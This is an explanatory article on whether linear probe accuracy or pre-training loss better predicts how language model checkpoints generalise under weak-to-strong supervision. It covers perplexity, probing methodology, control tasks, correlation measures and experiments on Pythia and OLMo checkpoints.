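# Linear probe accuracy and pre-training loss as predictors of how a language model will generalise

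## Checkpoints, probes, loss and weak-to-strong generalisation

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. During pre-training, usually the longest stage of training, an optimiser adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it more accurately predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a particular task, such as judging which of two replies is more helpful. During pre-training, they also save copies of the weights, called checkpoints. Anyone who has a checkpoint can run it, measure it or fine-tune it as though pre-training had stopped at that step.

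A checkpoint's loss on text and its linear probe accuracy both take little compute to measure. The loss is what pre-training works to reduce. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained to predict a label, such as whether a reply is harmful, from the model's frozen activations (the numbers its layers compute for a given input). Probe accuracy is the share of held-out examples that the probe labels correctly. High accuracy means that a weighted sum of the activations is enough to predict the label.

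It is an open question whether linear probe accuracy or pre-training loss better predicts how well a language model will generalise to new examples after fine-tuning or more pre-training. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, compared the two on checkpoints from two model families and concluded that probe accuracy was the better predictor. The strength of that conclusion depends on how they measured each quantity and on what "predict" means.

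### Pre-training loss and perplexity

At every position in a text, the model gives a probability to each token in its vocabulary. The loss at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that in fact came next. Pre-training loss is the average over all N positions:

L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens)

Suppose a model gives the correct tokens in a three-token text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. The losses are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, which average 1.39. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, here e^1.39 = 4, so the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among four tokens. If more training raises the last probability to 0.5, the average loss falls to 0.92 and the perplexity to 2.5.

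The first OLMo models (Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues, *OLMo*, 2024) have a vocabulary of 50,280 tokens. A model that spread its probability evenly over all of them would have a loss of about 10.8, which gives a sense of the range. Loss and perplexity always put checkpoints in the same order, since one rises whenever the other does. But a straight line will not fit both equally well, which matters when researchers compare strengths of fit.

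Loss must be measured on held-out text, meaning text absent from the training data, because memorised passages would make it misleadingly low. Groeneveld and colleagues measured perplexity on Paloma, a benchmark that samples 585 domains of text from 18 sources, and removed any training document with paragraphs that also appear in Paloma. A checkpoint's loss also depends on which text is used to measure it. Comparisons between model families need extra care because different vocabularies split the same sentence into different numbers of tokens.

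### Why some developers release checkpoints

Most developers who publish a model release only its final weights, which researchers can't use to find out when an ability appeared during training.

In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) complained that existing research on how models learn during training relied overwhelmingly on models or checkpoints that outsiders could not obtain. Their project, led by the non-profit research group EleutherAI, released 16 models ranging from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. All were trained on public data in the same order, and each comes with 154 checkpoints. In one of the team's case studies, models with at least 2.8 billion parameters did better on questions whose key terms were frequent in the training data, but only after about 65,000 training steps, 45% of the way through training.

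The 154 checkpoints are unevenly spaced. The team saved the untrained network, then the weights after 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512 steps, and then every 1,000 steps (about 2.1 billion tokens) until training ended at step 143,000. Eleven checkpoints therefore come from the first 0.4% of training. Those networks have learned very little, so if a researcher includes them, almost any measure that separates a barely trained model from a trained one will look like a good predictor.

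OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, followed with hundreds of intermediate checkpoints for models of 1 and 7 billion parameters, along with the training data, code and logs. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, went further and released the "model flow" of successor models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, meaning every checkpoint, data point and dependency from the first step to the finished assistant. They argued that any open release should do the same. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, placed more emphasis on compliance. They released intermediate checkpoints for two models from Swiss institutions, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, so that outsiders could audit each step of development, including changes in the data mixture.

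Developers still release intermediate checkpoints. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) keeps major ones as branches of the model repositories, and the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) accompanies checkpoints from six stages of training, from pre-training to reinforcement learning. To study pre-training itself, researchers need many checkpoints from a single run. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026), which studies the order in which abilities emerge, chose its models partly for this reason and used about 20 checkpoints from each. The models came from Pythia, two generations of OLMo and the LLM360 project.

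### Weak-to-strong generalisation

How models generalise from flawed labels has drawn particular attention because it matters for AI safety. Developers currently steer models by having people compare replies, then training the model towards the replies they prefer. This works while people can tell good output from bad. If a model writes a million lines of intricate code, its supervisors' labels will contain mistakes, and nobody knows whether the model would learn the intended task or the mistakes.

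In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) proposed a three-step experiment that replaces the human supervisor with a small model.

1. Fine-tune a small model on true labels. This is the weak supervisor. Its predictions on fresh examples, errors included, become the weak labels.
2. Fine-tune a larger pre-trained model on the weak labels. This is the strong student, and its accuracy against the true labels is the weak-to-strong accuracy.
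3. Fine-tune another copy of the larger model on true labels. Its accuracy is the strong ceiling, an estimate of what the model can do on the task with good supervision.

The student could simply learn to copy its supervisor, but it might do better because a large pre-trained model may already represent the task well. In that case, the weak labels only need to elicit an ability the model already has.

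To score the result, Burns and colleagues defined performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

If a weak supervisor scores 60%, its student scores 65% and the ceiling is 70%, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is (65 − 60) / (70 − 60), or one half. PGR is 0 if the student matches its supervisor and 1 if it reaches the ceiling.

PGR and accuracy can rank students differently. In a side experiment on images, the team used AlexNet, an old image classifier with 56.6% accuracy, to supervise two stronger vision models. One student reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, a PGR of about 58%. The other was more accurate, at 64.2%, but its ceiling was 74.9%, so its PGR was only about 42%. PGR can also mislead for early checkpoints, where the "strong" model may be worse than its supervisor even when trained on true labels. If the supervisor scored 60%, the ceiling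 was 58% and the student scored 55%, PGR would be 250%, even though the student did worse than its supervisor. Weak-to-strong accuracy doesn't have this problem, and it is the outcome that Yao and colleagues plot across pre-training.

The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family whose pre-training compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. Students almost always beat their supervisors, but the margin varied widely by task. On 22 language-classification datasets, PGR exceeded 20% even with very weak supervisors and often passed 50% for the largest students. On chess puzzles, it was near zero with the smallest supervisors and could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. On reward modelling, the task of predicting which of two replies a person would prefer, it was usually around 10%. This low figure is relevant here because Yao and colleagues compared the probe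 with the loss on the same kind of task.

Students trained for too long lost some of their advantage. When the size gap between student and supervisor was large, the student's accuracy on true labels often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data, because it began to fit the supervisor's errors. A modified training objective that rewards confident predictions, even when they contradict the weak labels, raised median PGR on the language datasets from about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap. The outcome that a probe or a loss is supposed to predict therefore depends on how the student is fine-tuned as well as on the checkpoint.

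Weak-to-strong generalisation also appears in open models. EleutherAI's interpretability team used a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters to supervise a Llama model with 8 billion, and found positive PGR on 21 datasets. On four others, all the models were close to perfect, so there was no gap to recover.

Burns and colleagues also ran a version of the experiment that needed less compute. They froze every parameter of both models and trained only a new linear classification head on each, using true labels for the supervisor and the ceiling and weak labels for the student. The trends were similar to those under full fine-tuning, although fine-tuning gave better results, and the team used the frozen version to try out ideas quickly. Yao and colleagues also report their accuracies with a linear head on a frozen model. In this setup, the student is close to being a linear probe trained on flawed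 labels.

In the same work, a linear probe trained on true labels reached 72% accuracy, averaged over some of the language datasets, while fine-tuning on true labels reached 82%. A linear probe on the final layer, the only layer tested, therefore missed a good part of what the model could learn to do. Fine-tuning on weak labels and then fitting a probe with true labels gave 78%. Fine-tuning had changed the activations so that a linear probe could read the true concept more easily, even though some of the weak labels were wrong, and a probe fitted before fine-tuning cannot measure that change.

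### What "predicts later generalisation" can mean

Yao and colleagues tested same-checkpoint prediction on 154 checkpoints of a Pythia model and 317 of an OLMo model. In this kind of test, a researcher records a checkpoint's loss and fits a probe, then fine-tunes that same checkpoint and measures the result. Repeating this along the whole training run shows how closely loss and probe accuracy track the fine-tuning results. A close fit would let developers skip much of the fine-tuning, but it would not let them predict results for checkpoints they have yet to train. The test is also fairly easy to pass, because most things about a model improve during training. Even the step count, which is already known, will track the results to some extent.

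It is harder to predict forward, using probe accuracy at step 50,000 to estimate what the checkpoint at step 143,000 will be able to do. Probes might do equally badly on two concepts at the earlier step but succeed on one of them by the end. The early accuracies would not have shown which one.

A developer may instead want to rank different models. Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?* They made 50 variants of a one-billion-parameter model by changing the training objective, data mixture or data filtering. They then tried to predict which model in each of the 1,225 possible pairs would do better after fine-tuning, a task where random guessing is right half the time. The variants were all the same size and trained on 100 billion tokens, so progress through training can't be used to rank them.

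Another task is to rank concepts within one checkpoint, for example to predict whether the model will generalise better on harmlessness or on helpfulness. Probe accuracy can rank concepts because each has its own probe, but loss cannot, because a checkpoint has only one loss on a given text, whatever the concept. Evidence that either measure succeeds at one of these tasks is not evidence that it succeeds at the others.

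Fine-tuning every checkpoint to test how it generalises can take a long time. Ettinger and colleagues report that developing their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs. Roughly nine of those days went on post-training, partly because the team ran each stage several times with different settings. At nine days each, 154 checkpoints would take almost four years. Fine-tuning a simple classifier takes far less compute, yet Yao and colleagues still describe their evaluation as months of cumulative computation. Zeng and colleagues point out that pre-training a very large model often takes months, and that a reliable indicator could let developers abandon an unpromising run early.

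Developers also want to know in advance what a model will be able to do. If they knew that it would soon gain a hazardous skill or surpass the people labelling its data, they could prepare tests and supervision before the training run ended. For this they need forward prediction, which a strong same-checkpoint correlation does not provide.

Burns and colleagues list as an open problem whether anyone can reliably estimate generalisation error without labels. In the situation that motivates their work, humans cannot supply the true labels, so nobody can measure the student's accuracy or the strong ceiling directly. A substitute measure would be most valuable there. Pre-training loss can be computed from text alone, whereas probe accuracy, as researchers ordinarily measure it, requires true labels for enough examples to fit and score the probe.

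## How probe accuracy and strength of fit are measured

Probe accuracy depends on several experimental choices, each of which can change it by a few percentage points or more. Comparing probe accuracy with loss requires further choices about how to measure fit, because a predictor can fit the outcome closely on one measure and only moderately on another.

### Probing a checkpoint

Suppose a researcher wants to know how easily a linear classifier can tell harmless replies from harmful ones using a checkpoint's activations.

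1. Collect labelled examples. Each is a text, such as a user's message followed by a reply, with a label y that is 1 if the reply is harmless and 0 if it is harmful.
2. Run every text through the checkpoint with its weights frozen, and record the activation at one chosen token and layer. This is a list of d numbers, x.
3. Split the examples at random into a training set and a test set, often in the ratio 4:1.
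4. Fit a logistic regression to the training set.
5. Use it to predict the labels of the test set. The share it gets right is the probe accuracy.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for every layer and every checkpoint.

The logistic regression in step 4 turns an activation into a probability:

p(y = 1 | x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·x + b)))

Here w is a list of d weights, w·x is the weighted sum of the activation's numbers, and b is a constant. If w·x + b comes to 0.8, the probability is 0.69, and the probe predicts "harmless" because that is more than one half. Fitting the probe means finding the w and b that minimise

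−(1/n) Σ [yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)] + λ‖w‖²

over the n training examples. The first part is the average negative log-probability of the correct label, the same kind of quantity as pre-training loss. The second part, L2 regularisation, is a penalty on large weights, and the researcher sets its strength with λ.

These measurements take little compute. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) probed dozens of OLMo checkpoints on one laptop, and the main experiments took about six hours of computing.

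### Choices that change the accuracy

The activation usually comes from the last token, because that is the only position where the model has processed the whole text. Reblitz-Richardson instead averaged the activations over all tokens.

The choice of layer often matters more. Yao and colleagues fitted a probe at every layer but mainly report the last one because, they say, it gathers the contextual information the model needs for its prediction. This suits their weak-to-strong students, whose linear heads use much the same activations. Other researchers report the layer that scores best, which can give a fairer picture of what the checkpoint encodes. But the highest of 32 noisy scores will tend to be too high unless they choose the layer using separate data.

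Regularisation matters because activations have many dimensions. In a model with 7 billion parameters, d is around 4,000. With fewer training examples than that, a linear classifier can almost always separate them perfectly, even if the labels are random. Accuracy on the training set is then uninformative, and accuracy on the test set depends on how strongly λ shrinks the weights. The right λ also depends on the scale of the activations, which in one small OLMo model grew about eightfold from the early layers to the late ones. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, deal with this by standardising the activations and fitting each last-token probe at eight values of λ, from 0.0001 to 1,000. They choose the value and the layer separately for each training sample. A researcher who uses the same λ for a whole training run may mistake changes in scale for changes in what the checkpoints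 encode.

The number of labels has a similar effect. Wu and Wei trained probes on models of different sizes, using between 32 and a million labels. One type of linear probe, which reads every layer, classified statements as true or false. To get halfway from chance to its best performance, it needed 8,200 labels on the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) and 240 on the largest (72 billion). The gap between the two models would therefore look wider with a few hundred labels than with a million. The same could happen with early and late checkpoints of one model, although these figures are for finished models.

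Class balance determines what counts as a good score. If 90% of the examples are harmless, a probe that labels every example harmless is 90% accurate. If harmless and harmful examples are equally common, guessing gives 50%.

Many probing datasets consist of minimal pairs, two sentences that differ in only a word or two and have opposite labels. Both sentences in a pair should go on the same side of the train-test split, or the test set will contain near-copies of training sentences. Small test sets also make the accuracy noisy. For a probe that scores 65%, the 95% margin of error is about 3 percentage points either way with 800 test examples and about 10 with 80. Reblitz-Richardson repeated one probe, tested on 40 pairs, with four different random splits. Accuracy first reached 70% at step 4,000 in two of them and at step 7,000 in the other two.

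Finally, the researcher can fit a fresh probe at each checkpoint or fit one probe and freeze it. A fresh probe tests whether any direction in the activations separates the labels, while a frozen probe tests whether the original direction still does. In *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) trained probes on an unmodified Qwen model with 14 billion parameters to tell true factual statements from false ones. They then applied the probes to statements that various things exist, to see whether the scores separated real things from fictional ones. The probes scored 84 out of 100 on AUROC, where 50 is chance. After the team changed the model's weights in two ways, both based on fine-tuning with invented documents, the same frozen probes scored 75 and 65. On a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, the corresponding scores stayed within two points of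 the original. The drop in the Qwen model could mean that the distinction had become harder to read or only that it had moved to another direction, and a fresh probe could show which.

Yao and colleagues fit a new probe at every checkpoint, which suits same-checkpoint prediction. Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, train a probe at one checkpoint and reuse it on later ones, which avoids most of the refitting if the activations stay similar enough.

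### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe is trained on labelled examples, so it might score well by learning the task from them, even if the model contributes little. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if the activations preserve all the information in the input, a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from them. High accuracy would then reveal very little about the model.

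They address this by giving the same probe a second task that the model cannot have learned. In the real task, part-of-speech tagging, the probe gives each word one of 45 tags, such as noun or verb. For the control task, they assigned each distinct word a random tag and kept it fixed wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might be a preposition throughout. Because these tags are random, the probe can get them right only by identifying the word from the activation and memorising its tag. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

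Most of the activations came from ELMo, a language model from 2018. The figures are percentages and, for selectivity, percentage points.

| Probe and activations | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, ELMo layer 1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, ELMo layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Linear, untrained layers on ELMo's word vectors | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

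On layer 1, the neural network scores a tenth of a point higher than the linear probe on the real tags, but it also memorises nearly all of the random ones, so its high score is weak evidence about ELMo. This is the usual argument for linear probes, although the linear probe also memorises many of the random tags. Forcing the linear probe's weights into a simpler form raised its selectivity to 33.0 and lowered its accuracy by only 0.2 points. Dropout, then the most popular way to restrain a probe, did not reliably make the neural networks more selective.

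Low accuracy from a linear probe doesn't show that a model lacks the information, because the probe may be too simple to extract it. Hewitt and Liang trained probes on ELMo to predict which other word each word depends on grammatically. With default settings, the best neural network probe reached 93.9% accuracy, against 89.0% for a bilinear probe (the counterpart of a linear probe for pairs of words), so the bilinear probe missed some of what ELMo encoded about grammar.

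On the real tags, probes on untrained layers score within 0.3 points of probes on ELMo's second layer, but the control task suggests that they rely on different information. The untrained layers preserve the identity of each word almost intact, and a probe can tag most words correctly from that alone. Word identity is harder to read from ELMo's second layer, so a probe that still scores 96.6% there must be using something else. The similar scores therefore don't show that training taught that layer almost nothing about parts of speech. Two checkpoints could likewise have the same probe accuracy for different reasons.

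*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the logic of control tasks. It introduced a method that tests a model through prompts instead of a separate classifier. The method reached 74% accuracy on randomly assigned tags, only about 20 points below its accuracy on real ones. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, this made it the least selective method in the comparison, although other experiments in the same paper suggested the opposite. The proposed explanation is that control accuracy doesn't come from the probe alone. Although the tags are random, the activations still encode which word is which, and a method that uses this information will do well on the control task. This is a good reason not to rank probing methods by selectivity, but a weaker defence of raw accuracy, which still can't separate what a model has learned from what its input already contained.

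Researchers still use control tasks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents selectivity as the check on high probe accuracy. But Hewitt and Liang's version does not work as well for whole replies as it does for words. A probe can memorise a word's random tag during training and use it in the test because words recur. Whole replies rarely recur, so if each has its own random label, no probe can beat chance on the test set, and selectivity is accuracy minus 50%.

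A control for longer texts therefore needs a feature that recurs. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used position in a model's step-by-step reasoning. Its probes predict which activations from that reasoning will succeed when inserted into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control gives all activations at the same position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among them. Against the shuffled labels, all 50 of the main probes had positive selectivity, averaging 0.28 for a Llama model and 0.26 for a Qwen model on a scale where chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

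For probes of harmlessness or helpfulness, the obvious recurring feature is vocabulary. A simple check is to train a classifier only on which words and short phrases occur in each text. Wu and Wei did this for 14 publicly available safety datasets and found that words alone predicted the labels well above chance on every dataset, and perfectly or almost perfectly on some. They therefore built their own datasets from minimal pairs.

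Reblitz-Richardson's results show that vocabulary can affect how early in training a probe becomes accurate. When paired sentences differed by a single morally loaded word ("betrayed" for "greeted"), a words-only classifier was 86% accurate, and probes passed 70% by step 1,000. When the moral meaning depended on context, as in lying to protect a brother or to humiliate him, the words-only classifier was 63% accurate, and probes took until about step 5,000 to pass 70%. The later probes still seem to use more than individual words. At the end of training, a probe fitted to three kinds of context-dependent sentence was 85% accurate on a fourth kind that shared almost none of the key words, compared with 60% for a words-only classifier.

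The untrained network is another useful baseline. On the single-word pairs, probes averaged 59% accuracy before training and 94% by step 4,000. Pythia's released checkpoints include step 0, so anyone who probes all 154 has this baseline.

### Probing a whole training run

Two years before the comparison with loss, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics*, probed 360 checkpoints of Amber, a 7-billion-parameter model from the LLM360 project. They used five datasets with roughly equal numbers of each label. The probes had to separate true answers from false ones, toxic statements from benign ones, privacy violations from acceptable uses of information, stereotypes from other statements, and sentences with randomly altered capital letters from the originals. The team split the examples 4:1 and fitted a classifier to the last token's activation at each of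 32 layers in every checkpoint, which made 11,520 classifiers per dataset.

Probe accuracy rose in the initial phase of pre-training and then fluctuated. It was highest in the middle layers, around the 18th. OLMo checkpoints behaved similarly. Qian and colleagues concluded that models can linearly encode these distinctions early in pre-training.

Yao and colleagues, who include four of the same authors, reused the procedure almost unchanged. They found the same early rise followed by fluctuation for harmlessness and helpfulness, this time in the last layer.

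Some of the fluctuation may be noise from the test sets. Once probe accuracy stops rising, it can do little to rank later checkpoints, and it is unclear how much the encoding of a concept still changes by then. Qian and colleagues also used a method that doesn't involve fitting a classifier to estimate how much information the activations contain about the labels, and this estimate kept rising through a much longer second phase. Reblitz-Richardson measured how much random noise had to be added to the activations to bring a probe's accuracy below 60%. Accuracy was flat from step 4,000 to step 36,000, while the noise required fell from about 18 to 5. Most of that fall came from the scale of the activations. After rescaling, the noise level was nearly flat too, at 14 and 15.

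Qian and colleagues made an early attempt to relate probe accuracy to a model's behaviour. They computed a steering vector from each selected checkpoint, the difference between its average activations for trustworthy and untrustworthy text, and added it to the activations of Amber's finished chat model. Vectors from checkpoints with higher probe accuracy tended to improve the chat model's behaviour more, a linear correlation they describe as relatively strong. Because they measured the behaviour of the finished chat model, the study does not test how well the probed checkpoints themselves would generalise.

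### Correlation, R² and rank correlation

Once there is a reading x and an outcome y for each checkpoint, the researcher can plot one against the other, with one point per checkpoint. Pearson's r summarises how close the points lie to a straight line:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages. It runs from −1, a perfect falling line, through 0 to 1, a perfect rising line.

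R² is the share of the variation in y that the best-fitting straight line accounts for. With a single predictor it equals r², so it runs from 0 to 1 and doesn't show whether the correlation is positive or negative.

Spearman's ρ is Pearson's r computed on ranks. The researcher ranks the checkpoints by reading and again by outcome, and ρ measures how well the two orders agree. If no values are tied and dᵢ is the difference between a checkpoint's two ranks,

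ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / [n(n² − 1)]

The following eight checkpoints are invented but follow the usual pattern. Loss falls steeply at first while accuracy after fine-tuning stays at chance, and accuracy rises once the loss is low.

| Checkpoint | Loss | Probe accuracy | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 0.53 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.52 | 0.501 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.54 | 0.502 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
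| 5 | 2.6 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| 6 | 2.4 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| 7 | 2.3 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| 8 | 2.2 | 0.67 | 0.65 |

Accuracy rises every time loss falls, so the two put the checkpoints in exactly opposite order and ρ is −1. But the relation is a curve, and any departure from a straight line counts as unexplained variation in R², so r is −0.74 and R² is only about 0.54. The best straight line predicts an accuracy of 0.47 at the first checkpoint, which is worse than guessing. It predicts 0.59 at the fourth, where the actual accuracy is 0.52, and 0.60 at the last, where the actual accuracy is 0.65.

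The probe puts two neighbouring pairs of checkpoints in the wrong order, so its ρ is 0.95, but its R² is 0.98. On these eight checkpoints, the probe is therefore a much better predictor than the loss when measured by R², but slightly worse when measured by ρ.

Probe accuracy has a built-in advantage over loss when fit is measured by R². Probe accuracy and accuracy after fine-tuning are both shares of correct answers, start near one half, and rise when the concept becomes readable, so plotting one against the other tends to give points near a straight line. Loss is on a different scale, and most of its fall comes before either accuracy starts to rise.

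R² also depends on how the researcher expresses the loss. Replacing loss with perplexity lowers R² from 0.54 to 0.17, because the first checkpoint's perplexity, about 60,000, is far larger than any other checkpoint's. The ranks don't change, so ρ is still −1. Researchers can often choose a scale on which a relation is straighter. For example, Wu and Wei plot the logarithm of probe error against the logarithm of model size, and a straight line fitted to seven Qwen models then has an R² of 0.94.

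R² depends just as much on the range of checkpoints. Dropping the three earliest raises the R² of the loss from 0.54 to above 0.99, because the remaining points lie almost on a line. Any comparison of R² between probe and loss therefore applies only to the stretch of training it covers.

The weakness of Spearman's ρ is that it gives tiny differences the same weight as large ones. The first three accuracies in the example, 0.500 to 0.502, differ by far less than the error of any realistic test set. If noise swapped the first and the third, ρ would weaken from −1 to −0.90, while R² would barely change. On a long plateau, where most differences between checkpoints are noise, ρ can be low even for a reading that tracks the large changes well. It is safest to report both measures, as Yao and colleagues do, and to look at the plot.

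### p-values, intervals and partial correlation

A p-value is the probability of finding a correlation at least as strong as the observed one if the two quantities were unrelated. With 50 independent points, an r of 0.28 gives a p-value just below the usual threshold of 0.05, although it corresponds to an R² of only 0.08. A tiny p-value is therefore strong evidence that the two quantities are related, but it doesn't show that the relation is strong. A smaller p-value for the probe than for the loss also doesn't establish that the probe is the better predictor, which would take a test of the difference between the two correlations.

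Yao and colleagues report a p-value beside each R² and ρ. The p-values for the probe match a test of linear correlation over 50 checkpoints, so they should not be read as the significance of ρ.

A confidence interval for a correlation gives a range of values compatible with the data. For an r of 0.80, the usual 95% interval is 0.67 to 0.88 with 50 independent points and 0.22 to 0.96 with eight. Successive checkpoints of one training run are not independent, so a correlation computed across them is more uncertain than these intervals imply.

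Partial correlation deals with a third quantity that might explain the link between the other two. The natural candidate is training progress, since both the readings and the outcome usually improve as training continues. For a reading x, an outcome y and the training step z, the partial correlation is

r(x, y given z) = (r_xy − r_xz · r_yz) / √[(1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²)]

Suppose probe accuracy has a correlation of 0.80 with accuracy after fine-tuning, and each has a correlation of 0.85 with the training step. The partial correlation, controlling for the training step, is then (0.80 − 0.7225) / 0.2775, or 0.28. Most of the apparent link would come from both accuracies rising during training. The formula removes only the linear trend with the training step, so using the logarithm of the step, or ranks, works better when progress is fastest at the start.

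### Pairwise accuracy and AUROC

Pairwise accuracy is the easiest of these measures to interpret. For every pair of models, the researcher uses either probe accuracy or pre-training loss to predict which model will do better after fine-tuning. The measure is the percentage of these predictions that are right. Guessing gives 50% on average. In the invented example, predictions from the loss are right for all 28 pairs, and predictions from the probe are right for 26, or 93%.

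A figure is more impressive when the pairs of models are harder to rank. Ranking a barely trained checkpoint against a late one is easy. Zeng and colleagues' pairs are harder because all their models had the same amount of training.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. Suppose a probe estimates the probability that a reply is harmless, and gives two harmless replies 0.9 and 0.8 and two harmful ones 0.7 and 0.6. AUROC is 1, because both harmless replies score higher than both harmful ones. Accuracy is only 50%, because all four probabilities are above one half and the probe classifies every reply as harmless. A misplaced threshold therefore doesn't affect AUROC, and a probe can't raise its AUROC by always choosing the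 more common label.

A high AUROC does not by itself show that a probe can rank checkpoints. Liu and colleagues, for example, used AUROC to measure how well a probe could predict which benchmark questions a single OLMo checkpoint would answer correctly. Averaged over six benchmarks, a linear probe scored 0.581 and a baseline fitted to the loss scored 0.580, both only a little above chance. A small neural network that used several layers scored 0.789. The linear probe and the loss baseline differed much more on some individual tasks. The probe scored 0.73 to the baseline's 0.52 on a set of varied reasoning problems, but 0.47 to the baseline's 0.62 on competition mathematics.

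## The comparison on Pythia and OLMo checkpoints

Yao and colleagues set out to show that a student can outperform its supervisor only after enough pre-training. Much of their paper is a mathematical argument for this, based on a simplified model of pre-training. They then fine-tuned hundreds of checkpoints to find out when the ability appears in real language models. The comparison between probe accuracy and loss is a by-product of that experiment, and its results are in two four-row tables in an appendix.

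### Students, supervisors and data

The students were all 154 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 checkpoints of OLMo-7B. The supervisors were smaller models, such as Pythia-1B and OLMo-1B, with about a seventh as many parameters. Each series of students had a fixed supervisor, so the students within a series differed mainly in how much pre-training they had received, and the earliest ones were "strong" only in the sense of being large.

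The task was reward modelling. The team used CAI-Harmless for harmlessness and single-turn dialogues from HH-RLHF for helpfulness. Each example has a user's message, a reply the labeller chose and a reply the labeller rejected. The "true" label is the preference in the dataset.

The team took three sets of 4,000 examples from each dataset. They used the first set, with its true labels, to train the supervisor and to measure the strong ceiling. The supervisor then labelled the second set, and the students learned from those labels. The team tested every model on the third set.

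Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, had already used CAI-Harmless with smaller models, and they explain how a model with a linear head deals with a pair of replies. The head turns the activations for each reply into a single score, s. The model's probability that reply A is the better one is

p(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B)))

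If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.3, the probability is 0.77. The model gets an example right when the chosen reply has the higher score, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. For a student with 65% accuracy on 4,000 test pairs, the 95% margin of error is about 1.5 percentage points.

That earlier study also found that the same student became more accurate when a more capable model supervised it, among both Pythia and GPT-2 models. The accuracies in the later experiment therefore depend partly on the supervisor, which Yao and colleagues did not vary across the training run.

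### How they measured each checkpoint

To measure the weak-to-strong accuracy of the Pythia checkpoint at step 10,000 on the harmlessness data, for example, the team attached a linear head to the checkpoint and trained it on the supervisor's 4,000 labels. They made 250 updates with batches of 16 examples, a learning rate of 0.00001 and a limit of 512 tokens per text. They stopped after one pass through the data to limit overfitting. The weak-to-strong accuracy is the average test-set accuracy over five such runs, each with a different random seed.

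For 471 checkpoints, two datasets and five seeds, this comes to 4,710 training runs, before counting any strong ceilings.

It is not entirely clear which weights the training changed. In the main text, Yao and colleagues report accuracy "using a linear projection head attached to the frozen backbone", which suggests that they trained only the head. In the appendix, they describe weak-to-strong training as non-linear probing that moves through a complex parameter space, which fits full fine-tuning better. If they trained only the head, a close correlation between the student and the linear probe is less surprising.

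The probe followed the procedure that Qian and colleagues used on Amber, including the 4:1 split. Both models have 32 layers, so probing every layer of every checkpoint on both datasets takes about 30,000 classifiers. The correlations use only the last-layer classifiers.

Yao and colleagues do not explain how they turned pairs of replies into single texts with binary labels. The natural way is to label every chosen reply 1 and every rejected reply 0. The probe then judges one reply at a time, while the student compares two replies to the same message. Comparing is usually easier, because some messages get worse replies than others and comparing replies to the same message removes that difference. Probe accuracy and weak-to-strong accuracy could therefore rise together without being equal.

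The researchers call the loss standard pre-training evaluation loss, but they do not name the text on which they measured it or say whether they used the same text for Pythia and OLMo. This would be a serious problem if they had pooled the two models, but they computed every correlation within one model.

### How accuracy changed during pre-training

In both models and on both datasets, weak-to-strong accuracy was poor at the earliest checkpoints, then rose, then levelled off and fluctuated. Yao and colleagues report that the best accuracies matched or exceeded those in earlier studies, and they take this as a sign that their set-up works.

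For Pythia, they say that weak-to-strong generalisation was essentially absent from roughly the first 15 checkpoints. Those are about a tenth of the series but cover less than 3% of training. In the schedule on EleutherAI's *pythia 6.9b* model card, the 15th checkpoint is at step 4,000, when the model had seen about 8 billion of its 300 billion training tokens.

Yao and colleagues describe the change as a phase transition, in line with their theory. In that theory, a student with too little pre-training starts so far from the right answer that noise outweighs whatever it could learn from the labels. With enough pre-training, it starts close enough to improve on its supervisor, until the supervisor's systematic errors prevent further improvement. The failure, rise and plateau in the curves resemble this sequence.

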